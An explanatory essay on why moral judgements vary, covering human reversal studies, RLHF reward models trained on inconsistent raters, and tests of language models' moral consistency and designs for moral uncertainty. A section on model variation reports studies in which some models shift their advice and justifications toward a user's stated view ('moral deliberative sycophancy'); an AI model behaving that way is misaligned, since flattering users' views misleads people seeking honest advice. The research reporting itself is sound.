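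If moral judgement works this way, a person who takes only a few steps will end up near where she started. This might explain order effects. Someone who has just pictured a man falling in front of a boxcar may start from that image when she thinks about Switch. But then longer thought should weaken the effect, and it did not in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

Even if randomness helps people find good answers, their final answers need not vary. The walker should explore at random but finish on the highest hill she has found. In the sampling account, variation is a side effect of stopping early, and Ruth would give steadier answers if she had more time. So the account explains why a sensible person's answers might vary, but it doesn't give her a reason to want them to vary.

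However, Ruth could make use of the variation by judging the gas leak on three separate occasions and following the majority. If each judgement rests on one fresh consideration, this would raise her chance of choosing the likelier option from 70% to 78%. Vul and colleagues cite evidence that when people guess the same quantity twice, their errors are partly independent, and more so if some time passes between the guesses.

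### Fitting the model to moral reversals

In the simplest version of the sampling model, everyone consults one consideration, which favours their usual verdict with the same probability, p. If we set 2p(1 − p), the chance that two answers conflict, equal to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reversal rate of 14%, we get

p = (1 + √(1 − 2 × 0.14)) / 2 ≈ 0.92

On this model, considerations that support a person's usual verdict come to mind about twelve times as often as considerations against it. That seems too one-sided for dilemmas that philosophers designed to be hard. But if people consult three considerations and follow the majority, p need only be 0.83 to produce the same reversal rate, or 0.78 if they consult five. So the reversal rate doesn't show whether people are fairly sure and think briefly or are less sure and think for longer.

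It is also unlikely that everyone has the same p for every case. The reversal rate of about 20% for the gas leak implies a p of 0.89, and the 8% for the surgeon implies 0.96. If half the participants never wavered, the other half would need a p of 0.83 to produce the overall 14%. The model also assumes that a person's p stays the same from week to week, that what comes to mind one week does not affect what comes to mind the next, and that nobody answers "Neither".

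The third session makes it possible to test whether p stays fixed between sessions, even if it differs between people and cases. If it does, half of those who reversed a verdict between the first two sessions should reverse it again in the third, compared with about 8% (0.07/0.86) of those who did not. The odds of a reversal would then be about 11 times as high for the first group. The actual ratio was about five, which suggests that some people's leanings shifted between sessions, although the comparison is rough because the "Neither" answers do not fit the model.

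Response times also count against the idea that people always consult exactly one consideration. If they did, unusual answers would take no longer than usual ones, but participants in the kidney study spent longer on their unusual answers to the divided pairs. Vul and colleagues discuss another version, in which a person keeps sampling until a set number of considerations favour one option. If Ruth stops when two considerations agree, and p is 0.7, she needs 2.4 considerations on average to reach her usual answer and 2.6 to reach the unusual one. This version leads to the same choices as taking the majority of three considerations, and it correctly predicts that unusual answers take longer.

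An experiment could test more directly whether sampling causes moral instability by randomly giving some participants five seconds per dilemma and others a minute, then repeating the dilemmas a week later. Sanborn and colleagues cite findings that people match probabilities more when they are hurried or distracted, so participants with less time should reverse more verdicts. Sampling would be hard to defend as the cause if they did not, or if people changed their answers just as often when every consideration favoured the same verdict.

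### Shortcuts to agreement

The sampling account does not explain which considerations come to Ruth's mind. Levine, Chater and colleagues offer a theory about this in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They argue that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit everyone, and that an ideal moral judgement is one that rational people would agree on if they bargained.

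Such a bargain need not produce the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving the second person all ten produces the highest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives them five each. The total is only $15, but Levine and colleagues think this is closer to most people's idea of a fair split.

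Real bargaining takes time and effort, so Levine and colleagues think people approximate it with two kinds of shortcut. They can imagine how a negotiation would go, or rely on what people agreed to in similar cases, instead of actually negotiating. They can also adopt standards that cover many cases, such as a way of weighing everyone's welfare or a rule against certain acts, instead of settling each case separately. On this view, judging by consequences and judging by rules are both ways to approximate agreement with less time and effort.

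Different shortcuts can give different answers to the same question. Before the six workers at the chemical plant know who will be in which room, each has a five in six chance of surviving if the visitor diverts the gas and a one in six chance if she does not. If they bargain at that point, they should all agree that she should divert it. If they bargain after learning where they are, the worker in the smaller room has no reason to agree. If Ruth does not imagine a negotiation at all, she may just apply a familiar rule against killing. She could therefore approve of diverting the gas one week, when she has time to imagine the first negotiation, and object another week, when she is in a hurry and applies the rule.

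If the quick rule usually gave the same answer as the slower method, this would be an efficient way to judge. But then Ruth's answers should depend on how much time and energy she had. The theory's own explanation of moral flexibility doesn't cover her case either. Levine and colleagues argue that people revise their standards when the world changes or when they discover better arrangements, much as they would renegotiate a contract, but nothing about the plant had changed between Ruth's two answers.

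Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody, why they feel a duty to provide for their children, or why many object when a desperate worker accepts terrible pay even though both sides gain from the deal.

In *Navigating moral cognition under uncertainty*, Kish Bar-On comments that people who bargain often disagree about moral principles and lack information, so bargaining involves uncertainty about moral rules and frameworks. She argues that researchers need to understand how people deal with not knowing which framework to adopt. Ruth faces the same difficulty, because she has to decide whether the workers' agreement is what matters before she can ask what they would agree to.

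### Adjusting to circumstances

Levine and colleagues think that natural selection produces fairly rigid behaviour, and that people adapt to new moral problems by reasoning and negotiating. Zhu, Lu and Chang give evolution a larger role, making an evolutionary case for moral diversity and fluidity. Such a case could support a disposition to judge differently in different circumstances or a disposition to judge differently even in the same circumstances, but only the second would help Ruth.

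The evidence mostly concerns the first. Maranges, Hasty and colleagues (2020), in *The Behavioral Ecology of Moral Dilemmas*, ran six studies with 1,503 participants to test whether childhood conditions predict people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas. They distinguished unpredictable childhoods, in which threats and resources fluctuated, from harsh ones, in which resources were scarce. They reasoned that people may benefit from looking after themselves and taking what is available now in an unpredictable environment, but depend on lasting relationships in a harsh but predictable one.

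The researchers used a method that separately estimates how strongly a person rejects causing harm and how strongly she favours the best overall outcome, so someone could score low on both. People who reported more unpredictable childhoods tended to score low on both, while childhood harshness made no difference. Lower empathic concern and poorer relationships statistically accounted for the link, which held after controlling for religiosity, political conservatism and personality.

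These findings fit the idea that early experience adjusts people's moral outlook to their surroundings, although the studies did not measure whether the adjustment helped anyone have more children. But the adjustment seems to be lasting, since the association did not depend on how unpredictable participants thought their present surroundings were. The studies compared people with one another and did not test whether any one person's answers varied more. If an unpredictable childhood gives Ruth a settled indifference to both kinds of moral concern, her answers may differ from her neighbour's but stay the same from week to week.

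### Hedging bets

Natural selection can favour random variation in some conditions. Biologists call this strategy *bet-hedging*, and it protects a lineage from bad luck that would otherwise strike all its members at once. Suppose half of all generations live in safe times, when trusting strangers is beneficial, and half live in dangerous times, when it is usually fatal. The table gives made-up numbers of surviving offspring per member of a lineage.

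| Lineage | Safe times | Dangerous times | Simple average | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trust | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | × 0.77 |
| None trust | 1 | 1 | 1 | × 1 |
| Half trust, at random | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | × 1.10 |
| All trust, but only in safe times | 3 | 1 | 2 | × 1.73 |

Growth compounds across generations, so a lineage's long-run growth depends on the product of the numbers, not their average. The trusting lineage has a higher average than the mixed lineage or the one that never trusts, but over one safe and one dangerous generation it shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size. The mixed lineage grows to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times its original size. The typical growth figures are the square roots of these products.

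This is the closest evolutionary theory comes to a defence of probability matching. If the wrong behaviour left no survivors, the best mixture would match the probability of each kind of period. The reason is the same as in the earlier case, where the value of Ruth's record grew with the logarithm of her right choices.

However, the argument holds only if everyone in a generation faces the same danger. If each person's luck were independent, some trusting members would do well in every generation, and the trusting lineage would grow at its simple average of 1.6. The danger must also be unforeseeable. The last row of the table shows that a lineage that can recognise dangerous times does much better by responding to them than by acting at random. Evidence that people adjust their morality to their circumstances therefore counts, if anything, against bet-hedging, because it suggests that they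 have useful cues, which would make random variation less valuable.

Bet-hedging also does not require any individual to be inconsistent. A lineage is equally well protected if half its members always trust strangers and the other half never do. So the argument could help explain why Ruth disagrees with her sister, but it gives no particular reason to expect Ruth's own judgements to vary. Selection could equally favour steadier judgement, and would have done so if it produced the trade-off system that Guzmán and colleagues describe.

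### What other people think of inconsistency

People depend on others to cooperate with them, so a habit that made them look untrustworthy would harm them. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) summarises 15 studies in which Tamar Kreps and colleagues tested how audiences react to leaders who change their moral views. In one study, nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral or practical reasons, and later reversed it. Participants thought the politician was more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support when the original reasons had been moral than when they had been practical.

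According to the University of Utah, the researchers had considered that audiences might see leaders who changed their position as courageous. Audiences generally did not, and even people who agreed with the new position thought the leaders were hypocritical. The effect was modest and not every study found it, but it was well supported when the researchers combined the results from nearly 6,000 participants. If something dramatic had changed the leaders' minds, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants gave them credit for courage but still considered them hypocrites.

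Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that these studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from a hypocritical one. That is a fair criticism of the studies as a guide to politics, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because she has no new experience or argument to point to.

She might hope to avoid the penalty by admitting her doubts from the start. Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* reports that the more certain people sound, the more hypocritical they seem when they contradict themselves. But people also lose moral standing by admitting to flexibility. In six studies with 3,545 participants in total, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*) compared people who said it is never okay to lie with people who said it is sometimes okay. Both groups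 then told equivalent lies. Participants judged those who had said lying is sometimes okay more harshly, although only the other group had contradicted themselves. In five of the studies, moral ratings differed by between 0.34 and 0.71 standard deviations.

Few participants believed that lying is always wrong. Yet when a speaker said it was, they seem to have taken this as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after catching the speaker in a lie. Huppert and colleagues also describe earlier games in which people thought less of communicators who first checked whether honesty would hurt their partner, because they suspected such people would lie more in general.

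Huppert and colleagues connect their results to evolutionary models in which people choose whom to cooperate with, so behaviour that others reward becomes common. If those models are right, social pressure favours people who profess firm rules and quietly make exceptions. This pressure would discourage people from wavering in public without making their private judgements more consistent, and a person who changes her mind in an anonymous survey risks no social penalty.

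Observers do not punish every inconsistency. *Selective (dis)honesty*, a paper on people who give overly positive feedback only when the truth would hurt, concludes that such strategic inconsistency can appear more moral than rigid honesty. Observers seem to value the sensitivity to other people's needs in these cases. Someone who is blunt with a confident colleague and gentle with an anxious one has a reason for treating them differently, which someone who varies at random lacks.

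### Flexibility that suits the judge

Observers may also distrust flexible people because flexibility is easy to abuse. Suppose Ruth would like to keep some money she has found, and each consideration that occurs to her has a 30% chance of favouring keeping it. If she consults one and follows it, she keeps the money 30% of the time. But if she keeps thinking until she finds a consideration in favour, she will find one 66% of the time with up to three attempts (1 − 0.7³), and 83% of the time with up to five. She can bias her judgement this way without inventing a bad argument or lying to herself, just by choosing when to stop thinking.

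This kind of variation could benefit her and even her descendants, as long as the people she cheated did not notice. It would be biologically adaptive, but it has nothing to do with responding well to moral uncertainty. Thinking for longer would make her judgement worse, whereas in the honest version of the method it improves it.

Self-interest is unlikely to cause reversals in hypothetical cases, but it may often cause them in ordinary life. Researchers could test for this by asking people to judge a case in which they have no stake, then giving some of them a stake in one of the answers and asking again. People who sample honestly would change their answers in both directions, while those who stop sampling when the answer suits them would change mainly in their own favour.

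## What do AI systems learn from inconsistent human judgements?

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements, including inconsistent judgements about harm and fairness. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), paid raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

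Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Boerstler and colleagues also used to work out how people weighed the features of kidney patients. In its simplest form it is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If raters choose A 60% of the time, the formula fits best when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

### One score, three groups of raters

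Suppose a user asks the chatbot about the gas leak. Answer A is in favour of pushing the switch, answer B is against it, and 60 of 100 raters choose A. At least three very different groups of raters could produce that result.

| The 100 raters | Choose A | Score gap | Would contradict themselves if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always choose A and 40 always choose B | 60% | 0.41 | 0% |
| Everyone is torn, and chooses A with a 60% chance | 60% | 0.41 | 48% |
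| 20 always choose A and 80 click at random | 60% | 0.41 | 40% |

The reward model learns the same thing from all three groups. Hiring more raters makes the 0.41 estimate more precise but doesn't show which group produced it. Asking the same raters each question twice would identify the first group. To tell the other two apart, developers could add some easy comparisons, such as between a helpful answer and gibberish. Torn raters would get these right, while the third group would get about 40% of them wrong.

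The final stage of training can hide the split, depending on the weight of a penalty that developers usually include to keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this stage, the ideal result is to give A with odds of 1.5^(1/w) to 1, where w is the penalty's weight. When w is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, as the raters did. When w is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time.

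The formula also cannot represent a cycle. When Ruth was torn between three theories, her usual choices among the three options formed a cycle. The scores that best fit those choices are all equal, so a reward model would treat her as indifferent between the options.

### Which answers express a preference?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that someone who chooses option A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But a random utility model treats that person the same as someone with no view or someone reacting to the wording.

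Researchers looked at PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Example | Share of the 44 cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real view | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
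| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task misfires | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Train on it |

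These percentages describe only the inconsistent scores, and they depend heavily on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives people something to have a view about, as a question about a role model does and a greeting does not. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definitions. It is also hard to tell a constructed preference from a genuine but unsettled one. If Ruth rated an answer about the gas leak 87 one week and 54 the next, researchers could not tell from the scores whether she had made up a view each time or had been seriously torn throughout.

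The paper proposes four checks: repeating a question, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to related questions. In the most alarming example, which came from the rewording check, one rater scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a differently worded version at 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. None of the checks would catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the task, such as by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

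### Does filtering remove noise or people?

If inconsistent ratings carry little information, developers might drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. For 18.6% of the requests, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the request harmful.

It is less clear that the filter removed noise. For this test, the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They did not measure whether people changed their answers to a repeated question. By this measure, someone who rates every request about reactors at 100 looks more consistent than someone who gives a student's question 20 and a sabotage plan 90, although the second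 person may be the more careful judge.

The more consistent half of the raters, whom the filter kept, also scored requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. If inconsistency were only random scatter, removing it should have left the average roughly unchanged. In a simulation that drew five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed 17 majority verdicts, while using only the less consistent half changed 11. So some of the changes may come from using a different set of raters, whichever half is left out.

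Filtering out uncertain raters could distort what a reward model learns. Suppose 30 raters firmly choose A, 10 firmly choose B, and 60 are torn and choose A 40% of the time. Together they choose A 54% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.16. If a developer removes the torn raters, A's share rises to 75% and the gap to 1.1. The reward model then learns that people clearly prefer A, even though 60 of the original 100 raters were undecided.

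It is still reasonable to discard the ratings of someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Repeating easy questions would identify such raters without flagging those who are inconsistent only on hard ones. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure", and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

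Even good checks may miss systematic uncertainty. *It's Up to Interpretation* argues that a reader's mood may change how they interpret a text, and that standard measures of agreement cannot distinguish this variation from random noise. However, its evidence comes from language models simulating raters.

### Three targets for training

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people approve of pushing the switch. Developers can train a chatbot to give the majority answer, to match the full distribution of answers, or to give the judgement people would endorse after reflection.

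The majority answer is the easiest to define and test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, often collected from the public or experts. Using the majority answer works well when nearly everyone agrees, but here it would teach the chatbot to approve every time and lose the other 40 people's view. Snoswell and colleagues object that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree, and they would rather test whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent.

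Training a chatbot on the full distribution of human judgements keeps the minority view, but the chatbot can use that distribution in two ways. If 60% of people approve of an act, it can approve in 60% of conversations and object in the rest, which is probability matching to public opinion. Each user then gets one confident verdict and no sign of the split. Or it can tell every user that people are divided about 60 to 40, which is more informative.

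Current models' answers vary less than people's do. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, found that repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. *CogGym* therefore asked models to predict the spread of human answers instead of sampling them repeatedly. But even a perfect prediction that 40 of 100 people will object would not show whether those 40 firmly object or all 100 are torn. Developers would need repeated answers from the same people to find out.

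The reflective target is arguably closest to what people want from moral advice. Philosophers distinguish *revealed preferences*, which people show by what they choose, from *ideal preferences*, which they would have if they were informed and thinking clearly. If Ruth would withdraw her approval after comparing the switch with similar cases, a chatbot that learned from her first click has learned something she would reject on reflection. It is hard to find out what she would endorse, because people often stay inconsistent after reconsidering their answers, as many participants in *Fallible but improvable* did, and framing may still sway them. Her reflective judgement may also depend on which arguments she hears first.

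Evaluations may not reveal whether a model has learned people's intuitive judgements or their deliberate ones. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions in 100 dilemmas with people's quick, intuitive votes ("System 1") and slower, more deliberate votes ("System 2"). Models agreed with the intuitive votes in 62% to 88% of cases, and with the deliberate votes about as often. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which people change their minds after thinking.

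### How much do the models themselves vary?

Some models answer very consistently when an identical question is repeated. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) covers 1.35 million separate requests, which put 20 dilemmas to ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Huang repeated some of the requests to three models between three days and four weeks later, with their reasoning modes off. The new answers matched the earlier ones 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

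Changing the form of a question had much larger effects. A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", but Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually answered no to both. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed free of this problem until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Its answers then leaned towards whichever verdict was affirmative, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. When Huang reversed the questions in a different way, the lean fell to about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, so the measured bias also depends on the wording.

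Reasoning made some models less sensitive to how the options were presented. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 was sensitive to words, labels and positions, but every effect was small at its maximum reasoning setting. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of the options' order but not the effect of the words "yes" and "no".

The labels on answer options have affected models' moral choices for years. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed an older model's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Letting models answer in their own words seems to make their judgements more consistent. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), changing the moral term in the question altered 27% of label choices but only 8% of judgements written as free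 sentences. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, those decisions agreed closely with the models' numerical ratings of the options (a median correlation of 0.87).

The way a user presents reasons in a conversation can also change a model's advice. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The simulated user asked for advice and gave one reason for an action and one against it. Reversing the order of the reasons switched the final advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Spreading the reasons over several messages, rather than giving both at once, switched it in 10% to 24%. The models generally favoured whichever reason came last, but this effect was significant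 only when the reasons came in separate messages. Remarks about the weather made no difference.

When the user stated a view first, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, though by as much as 75% in individual cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. The models' justifications changed along with their verdicts, which Tennant and colleagues call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. They used settings that remove almost all randomness, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the changes, though a few verdicts might have switched anyway.

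*Incoherent by Design?* tested whether models apply a single ethical outlook consistently. It used three versions of a question for each of four scenarios and three outlooks, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. In a scenario about lying to a dying mother with dementia, 78% of the pairs of duty-based answers contradicted each other. Across all four scenarios, the rate for duty-based answers was 25%. The paper reports a rate of 22% for utilitarian answers, although its individual results average 19%.

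These figures are weak evidence about current models. The three models were small, and the 78% represents seven pairs out of nine. The versions of a question also differed in substance, since one asked whether it was right to lie to the mother and another whether it was right to tell her the truth. In a worked example, one answer made the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and another on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted this as an inconsistency, but a person could easily hold both views.

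Training can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without making them much less dependent on who describes the conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model on moral argument cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the same conflict was told from each side, the model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training.

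### Why similar rates need not mean similar doubt

Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna contradicted itself on 14.4% of repeated requests, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed 14% of their verdicts. The match is a coincidence, since Huang's figure combines many question formats, but it shows how little we can learn about the cause of inconsistency from its rate. Ruth may have been tired in the second week, heard an argument, or kept worrying about the workers. Huang sent each request separately, with no record of the earlier ones, so none of this could have happened to Luna between requests. Luna's average position on the dilemmas barely moved, whereas some of the human changes seem to have lasted.

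Much of a model's variation comes from how it produces text. A language model gives each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a sampling step then picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. Suppose a model gives "push" a probability of 0.6 and "leave" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, its answers will vary like those of the torn raters. At a temperature of 0, it will pick "push" every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of language rather than ethics, describes variation between runs of one model as noise around a single fixed judgement.

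The 0.6 may not represent doubt either. A model could learn it from 60 people who firmly approve and 40 who firmly object, and then give varying answers even though none of those people was unsure. Training with a weak penalty could also produce a model that always gives the same answer, even if it learned from the choices of people who were all torn. A model may shift towards the user's view because training rewards answers people like.

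Models and people are both least consistent in close cases, but that doesn't show that their inconsistency has the same cause. Huang found that the form of a question affected a model's answers most in dilemmas where the model rated the two options about equally. A slight bias towards the word "no" would produce that pattern, because it can change the answer only when the options are rated closely.

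A more telling test, as with people, is whether the varying choices fit a mixture of coherent rankings. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for every pairing of seven moral principles. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices. A single ranking with errors could describe 60% of the sets, but a random utility model, which represents a mixture of rankings, fitted only 22%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

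When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both descriptions, but for at least three of them the resulting ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. This should make us more cautious about the study in which all 28 people's moral choices fitted a random utility model, because that study also combined answers. It allowed for sampling error as well, whereas Wasson and colleagues could read the models' probabilities directly and apply the limits exactly. The contrast between people and models is therefore probably smaller than it looks. The models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more coherent.

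## Should an artificial moral agent give the same answer every time?

Researchers who test language models usually count a changed moral answer as a fault. *SaGE* (2024), which introduces one such test, defines moral consistency as the ability to keep non-contradictory values across different types of situations, and notes that people often consider it the hallmark of ethics. It also warns that a model that contradicts itself could corrupt its users' moral beliefs.

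In their 2026 position paper *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that tests which treat consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and could do harm. They see consistency as a norm that good reasons can override, so a model may depart from it for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, as long as it makes those reasons transparent.

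Suppose a hospital asks a program which of two patients should get a kidney, and the program names one on Monday and the other on Friday. If a test on Wednesday found that the body of the patient named on Monday would probably reject the organ, the change was reasonable, and repeating Monday's answer would have been consistent but wrong. If the records were the same on both days and the answers differed only because of a random step in generating the text, nothing justified the change. The argument therefore supports changing an answer in response to reasons, but not unexplained variation, which meets neither of its conditions.

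Deliberate randomness is a borderline case. If a program reports that it drew lots because two patients had equal claims, that is a recognisable reason for holding the draw, but it doesn't explain why one patient won rather than the other.

Transparency is also hard to achieve because a model's justifications can change along with its verdicts, as the previous section described, so a plausible reason may not be what caused the change. The hospital could check by deleting the test result from the record and running the program again, several times in case the answers vary by chance. If the program still names the second patient, the test result was not the cause.

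### One kidney and three patients

A machine can represent moral uncertainty and still give the same answer every time. Bogosian proposed such a design in 2017, and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) sets out its steps and describes a working version. The program first merges any theories whose scores share a scale. If a theory only ranks the options, the program scores each option by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it. It then combines the theories by variance voting and picks the option with the highest total.

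Suppose three patients need the same kidney. The program has a credence of 0.55 in a benefit theory, under which the kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life, and 0.45 in a queue theory, which only ranks patients by how long they have waited. The table shows the rescaled scores, with benefit scores given relative to their average, which does not affect the result.

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Benefit score | Queue score | Weighted total |
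|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1 | +0.98 | −1.22 | −0.01 |
| Ben | 12 | 6 | −1.37 | +1.22 | −0.20 |
| Cara | 18 | 5 | +0.39 | 0 | +0.22 |

Cara gets the kidney, although neither theory ranks her first. She stays ahead as long as credence in the benefit theory is between about 0.41 and 0.68. No step is random, so the same records always lead to the same patient.

Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of a language model on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the three theories equal weight because philosophers support them about equally. The combined output agreed to some extent with commonsense morality. But the people who wrote the examples were not specialists, and for utilitarianism they rated only the well-being of the person in each sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. The scores can therefore misrepresent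 the theories even when they are combined correctly.

The designer also has to decide where the credences come from. If 55 of 100 people surveyed favoured the benefit theory, it is unclear how to interpret that result. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares two simpler disagreements. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, they need a fair compromise because there is no fact to discover. Moral disagreement might call for either treatment, or for applying a moral theory regardless of who disagrees. A designer who treats the survey as evidence should give less weight to people who are likely to be mistaken, while one who wants a compromise may have to count everyone equally. Robinson thinks designers should choose between these approaches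 by considering the moral risks of each.

### Steady rules whose answers still shift

A program without any randomness can still give different answers to what looks like the same question. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents by trial and error in a small grid where they could divert a runaway trolley from a group of people onto one bystander. In their first method, *Nash voting*, each moral theory has an imaginary voter with a fixed budget of votes for a series of decisions, and the program scales those votes by its credence in the theory. With two theories and a single dilemma, both voters use all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are in danger. If a second dilemma follows, the voters learn to save some votes in case more is at stake in it.

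The agent's answer to a case can therefore depend on what it decided earlier. If a hospital used such a program, it might give different answers for two identical sets of patients because earlier cases had used up one theory's votes.

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method adapts variance voting by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so the agent still responds to how much is at stake in each one. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change its answer. Suppose the number of people on the track varies evenly between 1 and 10. In a simplified calculation with Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.37. If the agent can also press a "doomsday" button, which both theories rank last, the threshold rises to 0.78. The button makes the spread of utilitarian scores so large that, after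 rescaling, the difference between harming one person and harming ten has little effect on the decision.

An agent with a credence of 0.6 would therefore divert the trolley only if there was no button. Its answer to each version would never change, so repeating either version would not reveal a problem.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) let the credences depend on the circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot has time to save one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, which many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties. Because it cannot forecast the blockade reliably, it multiplies its credence in the utilitarian assessment of the left room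 by 0.1, then rescales the two credences to add up to 1. This lowers its credence in utilitarianism to 0.13 for the left room, but leaves it at 0.6 for the right room, where the outcome is easy to predict.

A similar adjustment could make sense when allocating the kidney. If some medical records are missing, the program cannot reliably predict how many years each patient will gain. If it halves the weight of the benefit theory for all three patients and rescales, its credence in that theory falls from 0.55 to about 0.38, and the kidney goes to Ben instead of Cara. Stenseke and colleagues could accept this change because the program can cite the missing records as the reason for it.

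Adjusting the credences separately for each option is riskier. In another version of the robot's dilemma, the two theories are act utilitarianism, where an agent judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, where the agent follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in unfamiliar ones. The brackets show the adjusted credences.

| Room | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism | Weighted total |
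|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 (0.60) | 4 (0.40) | 2.20 |
| Right | 0 (0.13) | 3 (0.87) | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot goes to the right. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which says that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate it, but argue that this is less alarming than it looks. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

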